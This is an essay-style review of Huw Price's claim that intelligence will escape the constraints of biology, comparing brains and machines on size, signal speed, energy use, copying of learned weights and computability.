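# Can Intelligence Escape the Constraints of Biology?

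## The claim that intelligence will escape biology

For most of history, only humans could reason about distant things, make long plans and remake their surroundings on a large scale, and they did so with brains that evolved. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price predicted that machines would do these things too, and described the change as intelligence escaping "the constraints of biology". His prediction, the escape claim for short, is that intelligence will exist free of the limits that biology placed on human brains. Price saw this as a reason to study artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of human extinction. Critics from biology, philosophy and computer science have attacked the claim for very different reasons, partly because they mean different things by "biological".

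In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which would examine technologies that might wipe out humanity. The proposal came from Price, who held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, the cosmologist Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Price said that people "may well" see intelligence escape biology in this century or the next. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), written for the Associated Press, quotes a slightly firmer version, in which the escape is "a reasonable prediction" and humans are afterwards "no longer the smartest things around". Neither version gives a probability, and the period Price named covers nearly two hundred years.

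The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultra-intelligent" machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines produce ever more intelligent machines. Price's argument does not depend on such an explosion, because a machine that people improved slowly, by ordinary engineering, would also satisfy the escape claim.

### Price's argument

Price set out his reasoning two months later in a New York Times essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013). He treats the human brain as the best result evolution could find within fixed limits. The brain has to fit through a birth canal and survive in an animal that moves around a dangerous world. It also has to run on about 20 watts, as Price added in a later essay, *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*. Mutation and selection had to produce it within some tens of millions of years, starting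 from whatever animals already existed. None of these limits has much to do with intelligence as such. Engineers who build a data centre don't have to fit it through a birth canal or adapt it from an earlier animal. "Escape" in Price's sense therefore means exchanging biological limits for others, such as budgets and waste heat.

He next observes that this biological endowment has hardly changed for many thousands of years and compares it to Mount Fuji. The mountain's height represents how much intelligence humans have, which accounts for their command of the planet, and its shape represents the particular character of human minds, which people can hardly separate from their sense of self. Technology might now act like an artificial volcano, reshaping the old mountain or raising new, higher ones in forms nobody can yet picture.

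Price condenses the argument into three propositions, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human minds have the strength and character they have because of biological limits and accidents, and could easily have turned out otherwise.
2. Those minds nevertheless make humans what they are, and explain their success.
3. Technology will probably provide ways round the biological limits, either through changes to human minds or through machines of comparable ability.

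He concludes that the most important constant in human life may begin to change, and he sees no compelling reason to be confident that people will come through it well.

The argument depends almost entirely on the proposition about technology, which Price himself calls the most contested of the three. Human intelligence could have turned out otherwise, but that does not show that anything better exists, since a search under tight limits can still find something close to the best possible. The proposition about human success explains why a change would matter, but is not a reason to expect one.

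The account of human success also has a problem. If the brain has barely changed in thousands of years while human control over nature has grown enormously in the last few hundred, the brain alone cannot explain that growth, and tools, writing and institutions must explain much of it. Price partly allows for this when he says that cultural inheritance may have helped to form the mountain. The philosopher Alva Noë goes further in NHPR's *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014), arguing that humans were never merely biological and have been remaking themselves with clothing, pictures, writing and the abacus for as long as the species has existed, which would mean that some of the escape from biology happened long ago.

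### What intelligence does

Some doubters complain that nobody knows what intelligence is, so a forecast about it has no clear content. Price gives what he calls a pragmatist's answer: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." Roughly, it lets humans control their environment much better than any other species can. The question is then whether machines might one day control it better still, which can be asked without using the word "intelligence".

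Price makes the same argument against people who take comfort in believing that computers will always lack some human ability, such as writing philosophy or appreciating the sublime. Nobody expects an automated furniture factory to do philosophy, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous if it took over resources people depend on.

The philosopher David Chalmers has made a similar argument, as a participant noted in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*. His version needs only some self-amplifying capacity, provided that people can build machines with more of it than they have and that its growth changes things they care about. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is not trying to defend Price, but in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* he also treats intelligence as mainly a matter of doing, and defines it as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible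 means.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, has a more demanding notion of general intelligence. He counts seven abilities as the minimum, including setting one's own goals and coping with ill-defined situations. He holds that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be put in a form that an algorithm can handle, but grants that algorithms may beat humans at specific tasks. Price and Jaeger could therefore agree about many actual machines and still disagree over whether mastering separate tasks ever adds up to control of an environment.

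Price offers little on that point. He says machines already control things, since they drive cars, but a self-driving car controls its steering and speed on a journey somebody else chose. The escape claim requires control across an open range of situations, including ones nobody planned for.

### Two replies to the doubters

Price also has a more direct answer for those who see a fundamental difference between minds and computers. He calls its two parts "the blow to the head" and "the blow from below".

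The blow-to-the-head argument starts from the fact that human intelligence exists and that most of its work goes on inside the skull, where scientists can inspect it. Once they understand how the brain works, they will know, at least in principle, how to do the same thing artificially. When the University of Cambridge announced the centre, Price and Tallinn made the related point that biology has already shown that "dumb matter" can think in a container the size of a skull, which sets an upper limit on how complex a thinking thing needs to be.

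This argument answers anyone who suspects magic in the brain, but it does not settle which materials can produce intelligence. A chemist who understood digestion completely could build an artificial stomach, but would still need acid, and no amount of understanding would let a computer program digest food. The argument extends to silicon chips only if thinking is more like arithmetic, which an abacus and a pocket calculator can both do, than like digestion.

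In the blow from below, Price asks doubters how far up the mountain they think AI could get, whether to the level of ancestral fish or of early mammals. Wherever they stop, he asks what biology did next that no nonbiological machine could do. Under his pragmatic rule, only performance counts. He adds that he has no idea what a plausible answer would be. The challenge has force because brains evolved through small changes. Someone who grants that a machine could match a fish but denies that one could match a monkey has to find the small change at which engineering fails.

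One response is to concede nothing. Noë, who does not mention Price, in effect draws the line at the amoeba. He wrote for NHPR that a single cell seeks food and makes itself, whereas Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, answered no questions; people used it to play, as they use clocks to tell the time. The line is clear, but it may not answer Price's challenge. Noë is right that an amoeba makes itself and Watson did not. But his larger point is that the amoeba brings meaning into the world, and Price could reply that a machine without meaning might still take control of an environment, much as a machine without philosophy might.

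According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, Yann LeCun, who spent twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2026 that no machine could do what a ten-year-old, or even a house cat, can do. He was talking about present machines and has founded a company to build better ones, so he does not support the view that machines must stop somewhere. But his example does damage Price's picture, because the language models that fall short of a cat in the physical world also pass exams. If LeCun is right, AI did not climb the mountain from the fish upwards. It gained some abilities near the top while still struggling with others lower down, so "how far up" has no single answer. This weakens the challenge as Price framed it, but it does not give doubters a limit to defend.

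Price concedes that biology, for all its constraints, may have hit some fundamental maximum, in which case machines might equal people but could not surpass them. He also concedes that working out how the brain produces intelligence may be beyond human researchers, at least for the foreseeable future. Eyal Dechter, who was then working on an AI algorithm, quoted this passage in *Is AI scary?* (2013) within days of the essay and wrote that he was "not remotely worried", which he put down to many months of toil. His response is some evidence of how hard the problem looked to someone working on it in 2013. It counts for less now, because engineers have since built machines that pass exams without first working out how the brain does it.

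Price responds to both possibilities by asking whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on them. A decade later, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he stated a general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. The rule supports studying the risk, but it gives no reason to think the escape itself is more likely.

### Three meanings of "biological"

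Whether an intelligent machine would have escaped biology depends on what "biological" means, and biologists have no agreed definition of life that would settle the question. Competing definitions may number in the thousands, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*, and one response is to distinguish biochemical, evolutionary and metabolic life. The debate over Price's claim divides along similar lines. "Biological" can mean that a thing consists of evolved living tissue, that it undergoes cumulative adaptive evolution, or that it produces itself. NASA's working definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", combines these properties, but a thing can have some without the others. A mule is living tissue and sustains itself, but it is sterile and cannot start an evolving line.

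Price means living tissue when he contrasts future machines with the "biological machines" inside human skulls. The dispute here is about the substrate, the physical material in which a process runs, such as nerve cells or silicon chips. Computation depends much less on its substrate than digestion does. On one leading account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a system computes when its parts have the function of processing physical states by rules that depend only on certain differences between those states. Gears, relays and transistors can all add two numbers if they have enough distinguishable states and the right organisation.

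Philosophers call a process substrate-neutral if it depends on a pattern of causes and not on the material that carries it. Seth prefers "substrate flexible" because some materials, such as cheese, can't be made into a viable computer. If thinking is computation, it could also happen in silicon. Critics argue that living tissue does things no computation can reproduce. Seth leans toward this view of brains, but his argument is about consciousness, meaning the capacity to have experiences, and he accepts that AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways.

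Other critics define the biological by evolution. A population changes by natural selection when its members vary, reproduce at different rates because of their differences, and pass those differences on to their young. In Darwin's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, wolves with longer legs catch more prey and leave more young, who inherit the longer legs. One round of selection changes little. Cumulative selection is a great many rounds, each building on what earlier rounds kept, and it can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

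The definition does not mention cells, and theorists have applied it to cultural habits and to the immune system. Some critics say that machines are also products of cumulative selection and are therefore biological too. Others say that only living things can undergo cumulative selection, so machines will never evolve abilities of their own. A further objection is that machines, whether or not they are biological, will still depend on evolved beings: the people who build, power and repair them.

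The remaining meaning is self-production, or autopoiesis, the way an organism continually makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive. A cell makes its own proteins and fats, maintains the internal conditions in which they fold and fit together, and regulates what passes through its membrane. Jaeger bases his objection on self-production. He argues that an organism's primary goal is to go on existing, which nobody gave it, whereas an algorithm never acts on its own behalf because it works towards ends that a programmer or designer supplied.

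This kind of objection can be right about the word "biological" without addressing the claim, because the constraints Price lists come from living tissue and its history. A silicon machine that descended from earlier machines by variation and selection would count as biological by the evolutionary test, but the birth canal would not limit its size.

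## Which limits of the brain a machine escapes

Some of the limits on Price's list, such as the width of the birth canal, have no counterpart in a machine. Most do, and the machine's advantage then depends on how much looser its limit is and how useful the extra room is. The extra room is usually less useful than the raw figures suggest. The brain does best on energy, but that comparison depends on how much computing it takes to do what a brain does, which nobody knows.

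### Size and speed

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and fills about 1.5 litres, while a large data centre fills several buildings. A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull, but the skull may not have been the brain's tightest limit. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the journalist Douglas Fox argues that even if evolution found a way to fit larger heads through the birth canal, brains would soon run into physical limits because of the way neurons work.

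One of those limits is the time signals take to cross the brain. An elephant's brain is five million times larger than a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry neurons' signals, would be faster but would make the brain even bigger. Thinner axons would save space, but Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons may already be as thin as is physically possible, or close to it.

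A LessWrong post on *The Limits of Intelligence* pointed out that Fox's argument is about what could evolve, not about machines made of other materials. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and many fibres in the brain are at least ten times slower. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A fast axon would need 1.5 milliseconds to carry a signal across a brain. In that time, a signal in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres, so a machine that wide could have no more internal delay than a human brain.

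The gap between neurons' firing rates and computer chips' clock rates is even wider. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, but acknowledges that the true rate may be closer to ten times a second. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, which is at least a hundred million times the average neuron's firing rate.

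A machine wouldn't necessarily think a hundred million times faster than a person. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once. Even at those low firing rates, about 10¹⁴ signals pass through its synapses (the junctions between neurons) every second. Chips also turn only a small fraction of their parts' speed into useful arithmetic. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, an older AI chip with about 20 billion transistors. If each transistor did one operation per clock tick, the chip would do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It does about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times fewer.

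In *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post that started a long argument about how good the brain is as hardware, Jacob Cannell argues that one graphics processor roughly matches the brain in nominal arithmetic but has about 1,000 times less memory and memory bandwidth. Running a network the size of a brain would therefore take about 1,000 processors joined together. Those processors could run 1,000 copies of the network at once, but each copy would think at about human speed. A million processors could run more copies, but they wouldn't make any copy faster.

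Cannell's figures are for one kind of network on one kind of chip, and chatbots already write perhaps a hundred times faster than people type. Fast parts also help with tasks that require many sequential steps. A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, so a person's brain can complete at most a few hundred successive steps in a half-second reaction. A chip can complete several hundred million in the same time. One commenter on Cannell's post imagined a way of processing images that needed fewer operations overall but 1,000 steps in a row. Evolution would never have found it, because neurons are too slow to use it. Engineers can search for such methods, which seems a better reason than raw clock rates to expect that machines could do things brains can't.

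Carlsmith adds a limit that Price leaves out. The human genome holds about a gigabyte, far too little to specify each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or more synapses, so much of the wiring has to come from general rules and from learning. Carlsmith also illustrates Price's point that evolution had to build on earlier animals. Neurons signal by releasing chemicals, a mechanism found even in simple free-swimming bacteria, and animals appear to be stuck with it. Chip designers can store plans of any length and abandon a component that no longer suits them.

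### Memory, death and copying

Psychologists usually put human working memory at between four and seven items. The closest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the text it can take into account at once. In leading models this holds about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for several long novels. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a chess master may hold a whole position as one "item", and a model can miss a sentence in the middle of a long text. People have also long worked around this limit by writing things down. A machine doesn't have to keep looking back at the page, but this is one of its smaller advantages over the brain.

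AI hardware has a much shorter working life than a person, but a model can outlast the chip it runs on. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. A model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, and anyone who has a copy of them can load it onto another machine.

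Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, calls computation without this advantage "mortal". In a digital computer, designers make every transistor behave as a clean switch, so that the same program gives the same result on every chip of the same type. This separates software from hardware and lets the software outlast any one machine. A mortal computer would do without this uniformity. It could use cheap analogue parts that differ slightly from one another. Learning would fit the connection strengths to those particular parts, so the same strengths would be wrong for any other device.

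*The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which develops Hinton's work, describes the trade-off in a mortal computer. Its knowledge "dies" when the hardware fails, and nobody can copy its program to millions of other machines, but it could use substantially less energy because it would not have to force analogue parts to act like perfect switches.

A person's synapse strengths are lost at death and would be meaningless in another head, because no two people have the same wiring. A physicist can therefore pass knowledge on to students only through years of talk and exercises. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a network connection of ten gigabits per second can copy to another machine in under half an hour. A lecturer speaks perhaps 4,000 words in that time. Engineers can also train many copies of a model on different material and then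 combine the changes in their weights, so that each copy gains from what the others processed.

Miles's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* quotes an interview in which Hinton called the artificial neural network "a completely different form of intelligence". Copying is a good reason to take that description seriously. More room and faster signals change how much a mind can do, but copying lets a machine pass on everything it has learned, which no animal has ever been able to do. This may be the most complete of the escapes, though Price's original list, which is mainly about building and feeding a brain, doesn't highlight it.

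### Limits that any machine has

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A chip that ticks a billion times a second can't receive a signal from the other side of a large room within one tick, and a message across a kilometre of optical fibre takes about 5,000 ticks. In the brain, a signal on a fast axon crosses the whole organ in about the time that one or two spikes last. Relative to the speed of its parts, a data centre is therefore far more spread out than a brain. Engineers can shorten the distances or give the chips other work while they wait, but each increase in clock speed means that a signal takes more ticks to cover the same distance. Some jobs tolerate delay well. Ostrovsky notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that companies could train a single model across several data centres linked by fibre.

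Packing the parts together creates a heat problem, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven, while the brain gives off about 20 watts, which the blood carries away. Ostrovsky reports that less than half the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and a significant share of the rest goes to cooling them. Cooling is more an expense than a fixed limit. A commenter on Cannell's post calculated that water running at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, and warming from freezing to boiling, would carry off 400 megawatts. This is physically possible, though the pump would be hard to build.

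Moving a bit of data takes energy for every millimetre it travels, and Cannell argues that this can exceed the energy used by the computation itself. A synapse avoids much of this energy use because it both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, whereas a conventional chip keeps its weights in memory and has to move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cannell estimates the brain's advantage in moving data at roughly 10,000-fold. Chips can close much of this gap by using each weight for many calculations every time they fetch it, which works well when a model is serving many users at once but badly when it is serving one.

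Memory has held back brain simulation too. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large simulated brain, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. In November 2026 Epoch AI began to rate AI hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Its list of recent publications, *Our latest work*, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year by the new measure, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. Most energy comparisons count only arithmetic, so they somewhat overstate the machine's efficiency.

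### How much energy thinking takes

Ordinary computing erases information, and physics sets a minimum on the energy this takes. The physicist Rolf Landauer identified that minimum in 1961.

Consider a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose that each value is compatible with *W* microscopic arrangements of the cell's atoms. Before erasure the cell may be in any of 2*W* arrangements. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves only *W*. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, *k*, times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so the cell's entropy falls by

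*k* ln 2*W* − *k* ln *W* = *k* ln 2.

By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, and the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb an amount of heat *Q*. So *Q*/*T* must be at least *k* ln 2, and

*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature (310 kelvin), it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

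The brain's 20 watts add up to 1.7 million joules a day, or about 410 kilocalories, well below the 1,000 in Price's 2013 essay. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An arithmetic operation on a real chip erases many bits, and Carlsmith calculates that with present designs for multiplying numbers, 20 watts could support at most about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The number of operations per second needed to match a brain is much harder to estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and tried several methods. The one he trusts most starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. If reproducing the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per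 second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

For the machine, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second for each watt. One operation therefore costs about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by each estimate of its operations, and asking how much power the H100's efficiency would require for the same number, gives these results:

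| Operations per second to match a brain | Brain's energy per operation | Power needed at H100 efficiency | Machine's power compared with the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² J | 7 W | about a third |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 700 W | 36 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 71 kW | 3,600 times |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 710 MW | 36 million times |

The chip and the brain are equally energy-efficient if the brain performs 2.8 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. If the brain performs fewer, the chip is already more efficient. At his middle estimate, the brain is 36 times more efficient, which is a large advantage but not an inexplicable one. At the top of the range, a single artificial mind would use as much power as dozens of homes.

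The choice of chip makes little difference compared with the estimate of the brain's operations, which varies by a factor of 10,000 even without the extreme case. Differences in hardware change the result by only a factor of two or three. The most efficient chip on Epoch AI's 2024 list, made by Meta, does 50% more work per watt than the H100, and two more years of improvement at 40% a year would double that efficiency. Cooling and other overheads, however, at least double the energy used.

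Carlsmith's number is an estimate of how much computing would probably suffice to copy the brain's performance by following its mechanisms, not a measurement of what the brain does. There may be ways to do the same work with less computing. For example, multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a great many neural spikes, but a chip needs only a single operation.

Comparing the energy used for finished work avoids the difficulty. By Ostrovsky's figures, a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That would run a brain for 108 seconds, or a whole human body, at about 100 watts, for 22 seconds. Few people could write several good paragraphs in two minutes. Machines probably already use less energy than people for work that chatbots do well, although agents that reason at length use substantially more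 than chatbots. The comparison can't be made for work that no machine can do.

Learning can take a machine far more energy than it takes a brain. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, roughly what an average American household takes from the grid in four months. Training the final version of Grok 4, a language model released in 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. But a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, whereas every child has to start again, so a fair comparison depends on how many people the model would stand in for.

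### Falling prices are not falling energy

The cost of using AI has fallen fast enough to suggest that machines will soon surpass the brain on every measure. Roodman and Bye (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

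Prices cover much besides electricity. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, and suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. A reader of their article pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so prices may be low partly because they are subsidized. Chips have become only about 1.4 times more energy-efficient each year. That leaves a factor of about nine for everything else, including cheaper hardware, thinner profit margins and software that needs fewer operations for the same answer.

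The last of these does save energy, and Ostrovsky confirms that the energy and money needed to run a model of a given ability are falling quickly. But price charts don't show how much energy is saved, and the saving may disappear when people use AI for real work. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

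Still, software that reaches the same score with fewer operations is evidence against treating the brain's operation count as a fixed requirement for intelligence. If engineers can cut the number severalfold in a year on some tasks, there is no particular reason to think that evolution found the minimum.

### Is the brain close to the best possible?

Cannell believes that evolution came fairly close to the practical limits, at least in energy. He was partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had said that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could still improve a millionfold after machines match people, which could sustain I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Cannell expects a slower rise, because on his view machines will have made most of the available improvements by the time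 they match people.

Cannell argues that the brain wastes little energy. A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength and adds the result to others, and in his view even an ideal device needs far more than one Landauer limit's worth of energy to do that reliably. He therefore thinks it is wrong to compare a synapse with a switch that flips one bit. He also counts the energy needed to move signals along the brain's wiring, which he thinks makes up most of the total. He limits the claim to conventional computers and doesn't say that brains are optimal in every respect.

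Carlsmith's figures suggest that the two sides disagree largely about what to count, rather than about physics. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain uses about 7 million times the Landauer limit per operation if each operation erases a single bit, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure of a million. If each operation has to erase as many bits as a present-day multiplier does, the excess falls to about 10,000 times the limit, and at 10¹⁷ operations per second it falls to about 100.

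Cannell's physics has also been disputed. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell's post, rejects the post's thermodynamic analysis as flawed. Another critic observed that ordinary Ethernet cable uses much less energy to carry bits than Cannell's formula for wires implies at the cable's voltage; the defence was that the formula closely matches the electrical properties of an idealised wire. Two physicists who spoke to Carlsmith also doubted that nerves are near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than the few bits in the message require. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert similarly says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along its axon.

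Even the Landauer limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer would undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing them, and could in principle use less energy than the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on such machines, estimates that research on them has received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. Reversible computers also have overheads, so for now they are only a reason not to call the limit absolute.

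To my mind the most telling replies, as a matter of relevance to Price, leave the physics alone.

A company can buy enough electricity to run a kilowatt brain, which an animal that had to find its own food could not sustain. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized artificial mind would draw about a kilowatt, close to the 700 watts that Carlsmith's middle estimate implies. One commenter put the electricity at about $2,000 a year, which is very little for a worker of human ability. Cannell concedes that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the energy they run on. Another commenter drew a comparison with flight: birds fly more miles per calorie than aircraft do, but aircraft burn cheap fuel and get from New York to London much sooner.

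Miles defends a different kind of ceiling. He argues that once language and culture allowed people to live in very large groups, natural selection stopped rewarding greater intelligence, so no evolved species anywhere will become much more intelligent than humans. This is a bold generalization from one planet's history to the whole universe. But even if Miles is right, the ceiling comes from what selection rewards, not from physical limits, and engineers can try to build more intelligent machines whether or not selection would favor them. On this point Miles's argument supports Price, because it offers a reason why evolution would have stopped well short of any physical maximum.

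### Going back to living hardware

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf draws the opposite conclusion from the brain's energy efficiency. In an Aeon essay quoted in Afflictor's *Is Biological Intelligence Really A Universal Dead-End*, he suggests that intelligence may have moved back and forth between living beings and machines for aeons. Machine intelligences might find that their hardware uses too much energy and return to a "quieter but more efficient, organic existence", so their escape from biology would be temporary.

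Small experiments in this direction already exist. In 2022 researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and their colleagues reported that about 800,000 living neurons in a dish had improved at the video game Pong, a task far simpler than those language models perform. In 2025 the company began to sell the CL1, which keeps human neurons alive on a silicon chip and lets customers program them. The cells need nutrients, a steady temperature and the removal of waste, and they live for up to about six months. This is a clear case of mortal computation, because whatever the culture has learned is lost when it dies.

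Brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips imitate how the brain works without using living cells. They keep memory next to the circuits that compute, and their artificial neurons use power mainly when they fire. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. At that rate, a machine with about 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, would need nearly 200 kilowatts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Intel because Hala Point's neurons can run much faster than living ones, but it shows that imitating the brain's layout isn't enough by itself to match the brain's efficiency. Conventional AI chips still power every frontier AI product, according to Epoch AI's overview of November 2026.

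Scharf's suggestion looks weak under present conditions. Energy costs little compared with chips, as Ostrovsky notes, and a machine that moved into living tissue would lose the ability to copy what it knows. The case would be stronger in a distant future where hardware was almost free but energy was not, particularly if the brain's true operation count is near the top of Carlsmith's range. Even then, the tissue would not have to resemble a human brain. Engineers could fill a warehouse with neurons grown in a tank, without the limit that birth places on the size of a human brain.

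## The case that engineered computation can match living brains

More room, faster signals and perfect copying help a machine only if it can do what a brain does. Four separate arguments support the view that machines can: one about what computers can simulate, one about materials, one about copying a brain and one about evolution. People often treat them as one, as Price tends to in short replies to doubters, but they have different premises and some are much better than others.

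### What a universal computer can do

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by fixed rules, and businesses and governments employed thousands of them. The logicians Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, working separately, tried to define what such a person could work out in principle using an "effective" method, such as long multiplication. An effective method has finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight from the person following it with pencil and paper. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, and the Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine, a design that nearly every modern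 computer follows.

The Church-Turing thesis doesn't show that a computer can simulate a brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, the thesis concerns what a clerk can calculate by rote, and Turing's and Church's arguments for it don't rule out a machine, or an organ, whose behaviour no clerk could calculate. Some philosophers think it does. Even John Searle, a famous critic of AI, thinks a computer could obviously simulate a brain, because by Church's thesis it can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) was right to ask people to "stop invoking Church-Turing as a trump card" for computational theories of mind.

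Most mathematical functions have no program that computes them. An infinite list can include every possible program, but no list can include every function from whole numbers to whole numbers. For example, no program computes the function that takes a description of any Turing machine and gives 1 if that machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. If brains relied on functions like this, no ordinary computer could match them.

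What bears on brains is a later and much bolder claim, which the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram put forward independently in 1985. With it, the argument runs as follows:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.
3. So a universal Turing machine can simulate the brain to any specified degree of accuracy.

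The words about accuracy are there because the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, and a digital computer can only approximate most of its values. The approximation probably doesn't matter, because neurons are noisy, and a brain that depended on infinitely precise voltages would go wrong with every slight change of temperature.

Nobody has established the physical claim. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in an article also called *The Church-Turing Thesis*, say they know of "not a shred of evidence" that even a stronger version of the claim is false in the actual universe, but they consider it "most premature" to assert that it is true. Theorists have proposed exotic counterexamples. In one, a wave develops from a state that a program can compute into one that no program can, though nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. In another, a computer on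 Earth calculates forever while its user flies into a rotating black hole, where gravity slows the user's clock so much that the entire endless calculation takes place within an hour on that clock.

Neither of these resembles anything in a brain. A defender can also drop the claim about all physical systems and keep only the one about brains. Critics then have to find a process in living brains that no program can approximate, and some theorists of life believe one exists.

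Even if the physical claim is true, it sets no limit on how long the simulation takes. *Computation and the Brain* allows a Turing machine "enough time (maybe infinite time)" to mimic a brain, but a machine that needed a century for each thought would be too slow to control anything. Computer scientists have a further thesis, that an ordinary computer can imitate any other physically reasonable one without an explosive increase in running time, but quantum computers may refute it. So universality alone can't support the escape claim, which also needs an estimate like Carlsmith's of how much computing a brain's work takes. Carlsmith's figures suggest that existing hardware is fast enough.

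### The same function in different materials

The case that engineered computation can match living brains depends on whether intelligence is multiply realisable, meaning that different materials or structures can perform the same function. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s by pointing out that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is built very differently from a human one. The argument's first premise is that intelligence depends on what the parts of a system do for one another, and its second is that parts made of something else could do the same.

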